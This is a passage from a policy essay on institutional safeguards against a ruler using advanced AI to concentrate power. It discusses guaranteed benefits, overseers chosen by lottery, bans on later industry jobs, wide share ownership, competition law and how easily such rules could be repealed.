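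This trial is the best evidence that reducing people's dependence weakens a politician's hold on them. But the families in it lived in a democracy with secret ballots, so they could use their independence to vote against the mayor. They were also poor. An engineer with $40 million doesn't need a cistern, and a ruler would probably offer her more wealth or status.

### Benefits that nobody can withdraw

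If AI replaced most jobs and people lived on monthly payments from the state, they would depend on someone continuing to send the money, whereas a cistern keeps collecting rain whatever its owner's politics. A law could at least entitle everyone to the same amount, so that officials couldn't cut off their critics one by one.

Such a law doesn't stop a government from cutting everyone's payment at once. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for it, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the dividend depended on annual approval like other spending. The veto didn't single out his opponents, but a ruler who didn't fear elections could cut the payment whenever he liked.

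The same principle could apply to AI. Davidson and colleagues want auditors, courts and legislators from every major party to have access to advanced systems. If the law guaranteed that access and several companies could supply it, a ruler would find it harder to reward a loyal judge with better AI or punish an independent one by taking it away.

Guaranteed benefits cost far more than targeted favours and give a ruler less control, so he is unlikely to introduce them willingly.

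### Overseers whom nobody can groom

If a ruler knows who will sit on an oversight board in ten years, he can start helping those people's careers now. He can't do this if the members are chosen by lottery. Ancient Athens eventually assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of a trial, which left little time to bribe them. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials at random from the whole population. France, Canada and Ireland have used randomly chosen citizens' assemblies to discuss particular issues.

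Carvalho accepts that randomly chosen members may know less than elected ones and that nobody can vote them out. He thinks this will matter less once AI supplies most of the expertise, and that protecting the public from a narrow elite will be more important. But members who know little may rely heavily on AI advisers, and whoever controls those advisers could steer them without paying anybody. A ruler can also bribe members once he knows their names, so they would need short terms and probably secret votes.

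Fixed terms are meant to free overseers from worrying about their jobs. In the period when connections brought Britain's colonial governors better posts, the governors already served fixed six-year terms, but the minister still decided where they went next. A single long term, after which the government could not appoint the overseer to another post, would remove the temptation to please the government in return for one. But the country would be stuck with a bad overseer until the term ended. A fixed term also doesn't protect an overseer whom the ruler can dismiss. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his.

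Banning an overseer from later working for the companies she regulated could remove her hope of a better job there, but the ban would have to be long. If the job in the earlier example paid her $500,000 a year more for the last ten years of her career, a two-year ban would remove only a fifth of the extra $5 million. A lifetime ban would remove all of it, but many people who understand AI would then refuse to become regulators unless the government paid them much more. It also couldn't easily stop the company from hiring her husband instead.

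Requiring key people to disclose their gifts, shares and job offers would help others notice when they are being bought off. Brazil's federal government has used lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit for corruption. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023), in *Does Combating Corruption Reduce Clientelism?*, found that these audits reduced both politicians' campaign handouts and citizens' demands for favours. But the auditors worked for the federal government, which the mayors didn't control, and a national ruler has no such authority above him. Disclosure rules also invade the privacy of honest people, and they don't cover someone who has only been given a hint about a future job.

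### Owning AI and controlling it

If every citizen held shares in AI companies, people wouldn't have to rely on a ruler's generosity for their income. The government would have to buy the shares from their current owners, which would be expensive, or take them, which would provoke a fight. It would also have to keep ownership from becoming concentrated again. In 1992 Russia began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and other insiders gained control of many of the companies.

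Even lasting ownership might give people little control. Carvalho describes an investor who buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten more worth $1 billion each. The investor controls companies worth $300 billion, but his share of them is worth only about $90 billion, so the public could own the other 70 percent and still lose every vote.

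Carvalho therefore wants competition authorities to measure how much of the economy one person or organisation controls, as well as each company's share of its market. He argues this was the original purpose of American competition law, whose author, Senator John Sherman, compared the head of a monopoly to a king. If there were several strong AI companies, buyers would have an alternative if one abused its power. But breaking up companies or blocking mergers may slow innovation, and complex cases often take years, while an AI company could pull ahead much faster. Carvalho expects the industry to lobby hard against such a policy. He thinks citizens may have to rely on rivalry within the elite to get it adopted, but a ruler could end that rivalry by rewarding both sides.

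Sharing wealth does not necessarily share the power to refuse. An American juror can prevent a conviction by refusing to vote for it, despite owning no part of the court, while a citizen with a generous AI dividend may be unable to prevent anything. Guaranteed payments and wide share ownership mainly spread wealth. This makes people harder to buy, but it protects against a ruler only if those people also have votes that count, work that he needs or control over some of the machines.

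The most direct way to share the power to refuse would be to give many groups advanced AI of their own. But Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that if such AI spread rapidly outside governments, it could leave states too weak to govern. Requiring several groups to approve the most dangerous uses would avoid some of this danger, but any of them could then delay an urgent decision.

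### Could a ruler simply repeal the rules?

A ruler could repeal almost any of these rules if he won over enough people, and how many he needs depends on where the rule is written. A presidential order extended the Pendleton Act in 1893. Forethought notes that only a Defense Department directive governs America's autonomous weapons, and that the government could rescind it at any time. A statute is safer because repealing it takes a vote of Congress. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses and the approval of 38 states, which makes a constitutional protection hard to remove but equally hard to introduce.

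Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that someone trying to seize power could remove some of the safeguards they propose. They still expect the safeguards to help, partly because many leaders would take power only if it were easy. Repealing a safeguard also takes time and may alert other powerful people who would lose by it. That warning is useful only while those people can still act on it, so rules against concentrated power would have to be in place before AI could replace the people who enforce them.

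Such rules may be easiest to agree on before anyone knows who will have the strongest AI, because even powerful people then have reason to fear that somebody else will. Forethought suggests that the defence and intelligence bills the US Congress has to pass every year offer regular opportunities to adopt them. It also suggests that AI researchers individually pledge not to work on certain uses while companies still need them. A ruler could offer researchers more money to break the pledge, but he would have to bribe many of them, and any one who refused could tell the public.

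Other countries would still have their own AI even if a ruler repealed every domestic rule. Carvalho wants democracies other than the United States to build and control their own systems, so that no single government or group of companies can dictate to the rest. This would be expensive, and several of the projects he lists depend on chips from one American company, Nvidia. A foreign government can also make a deal with a ruler, as oil buyers have done with many dictators. But the ruler can't dismiss that government's officials or change its laws, and would have to offer it something worth as much as its independence.
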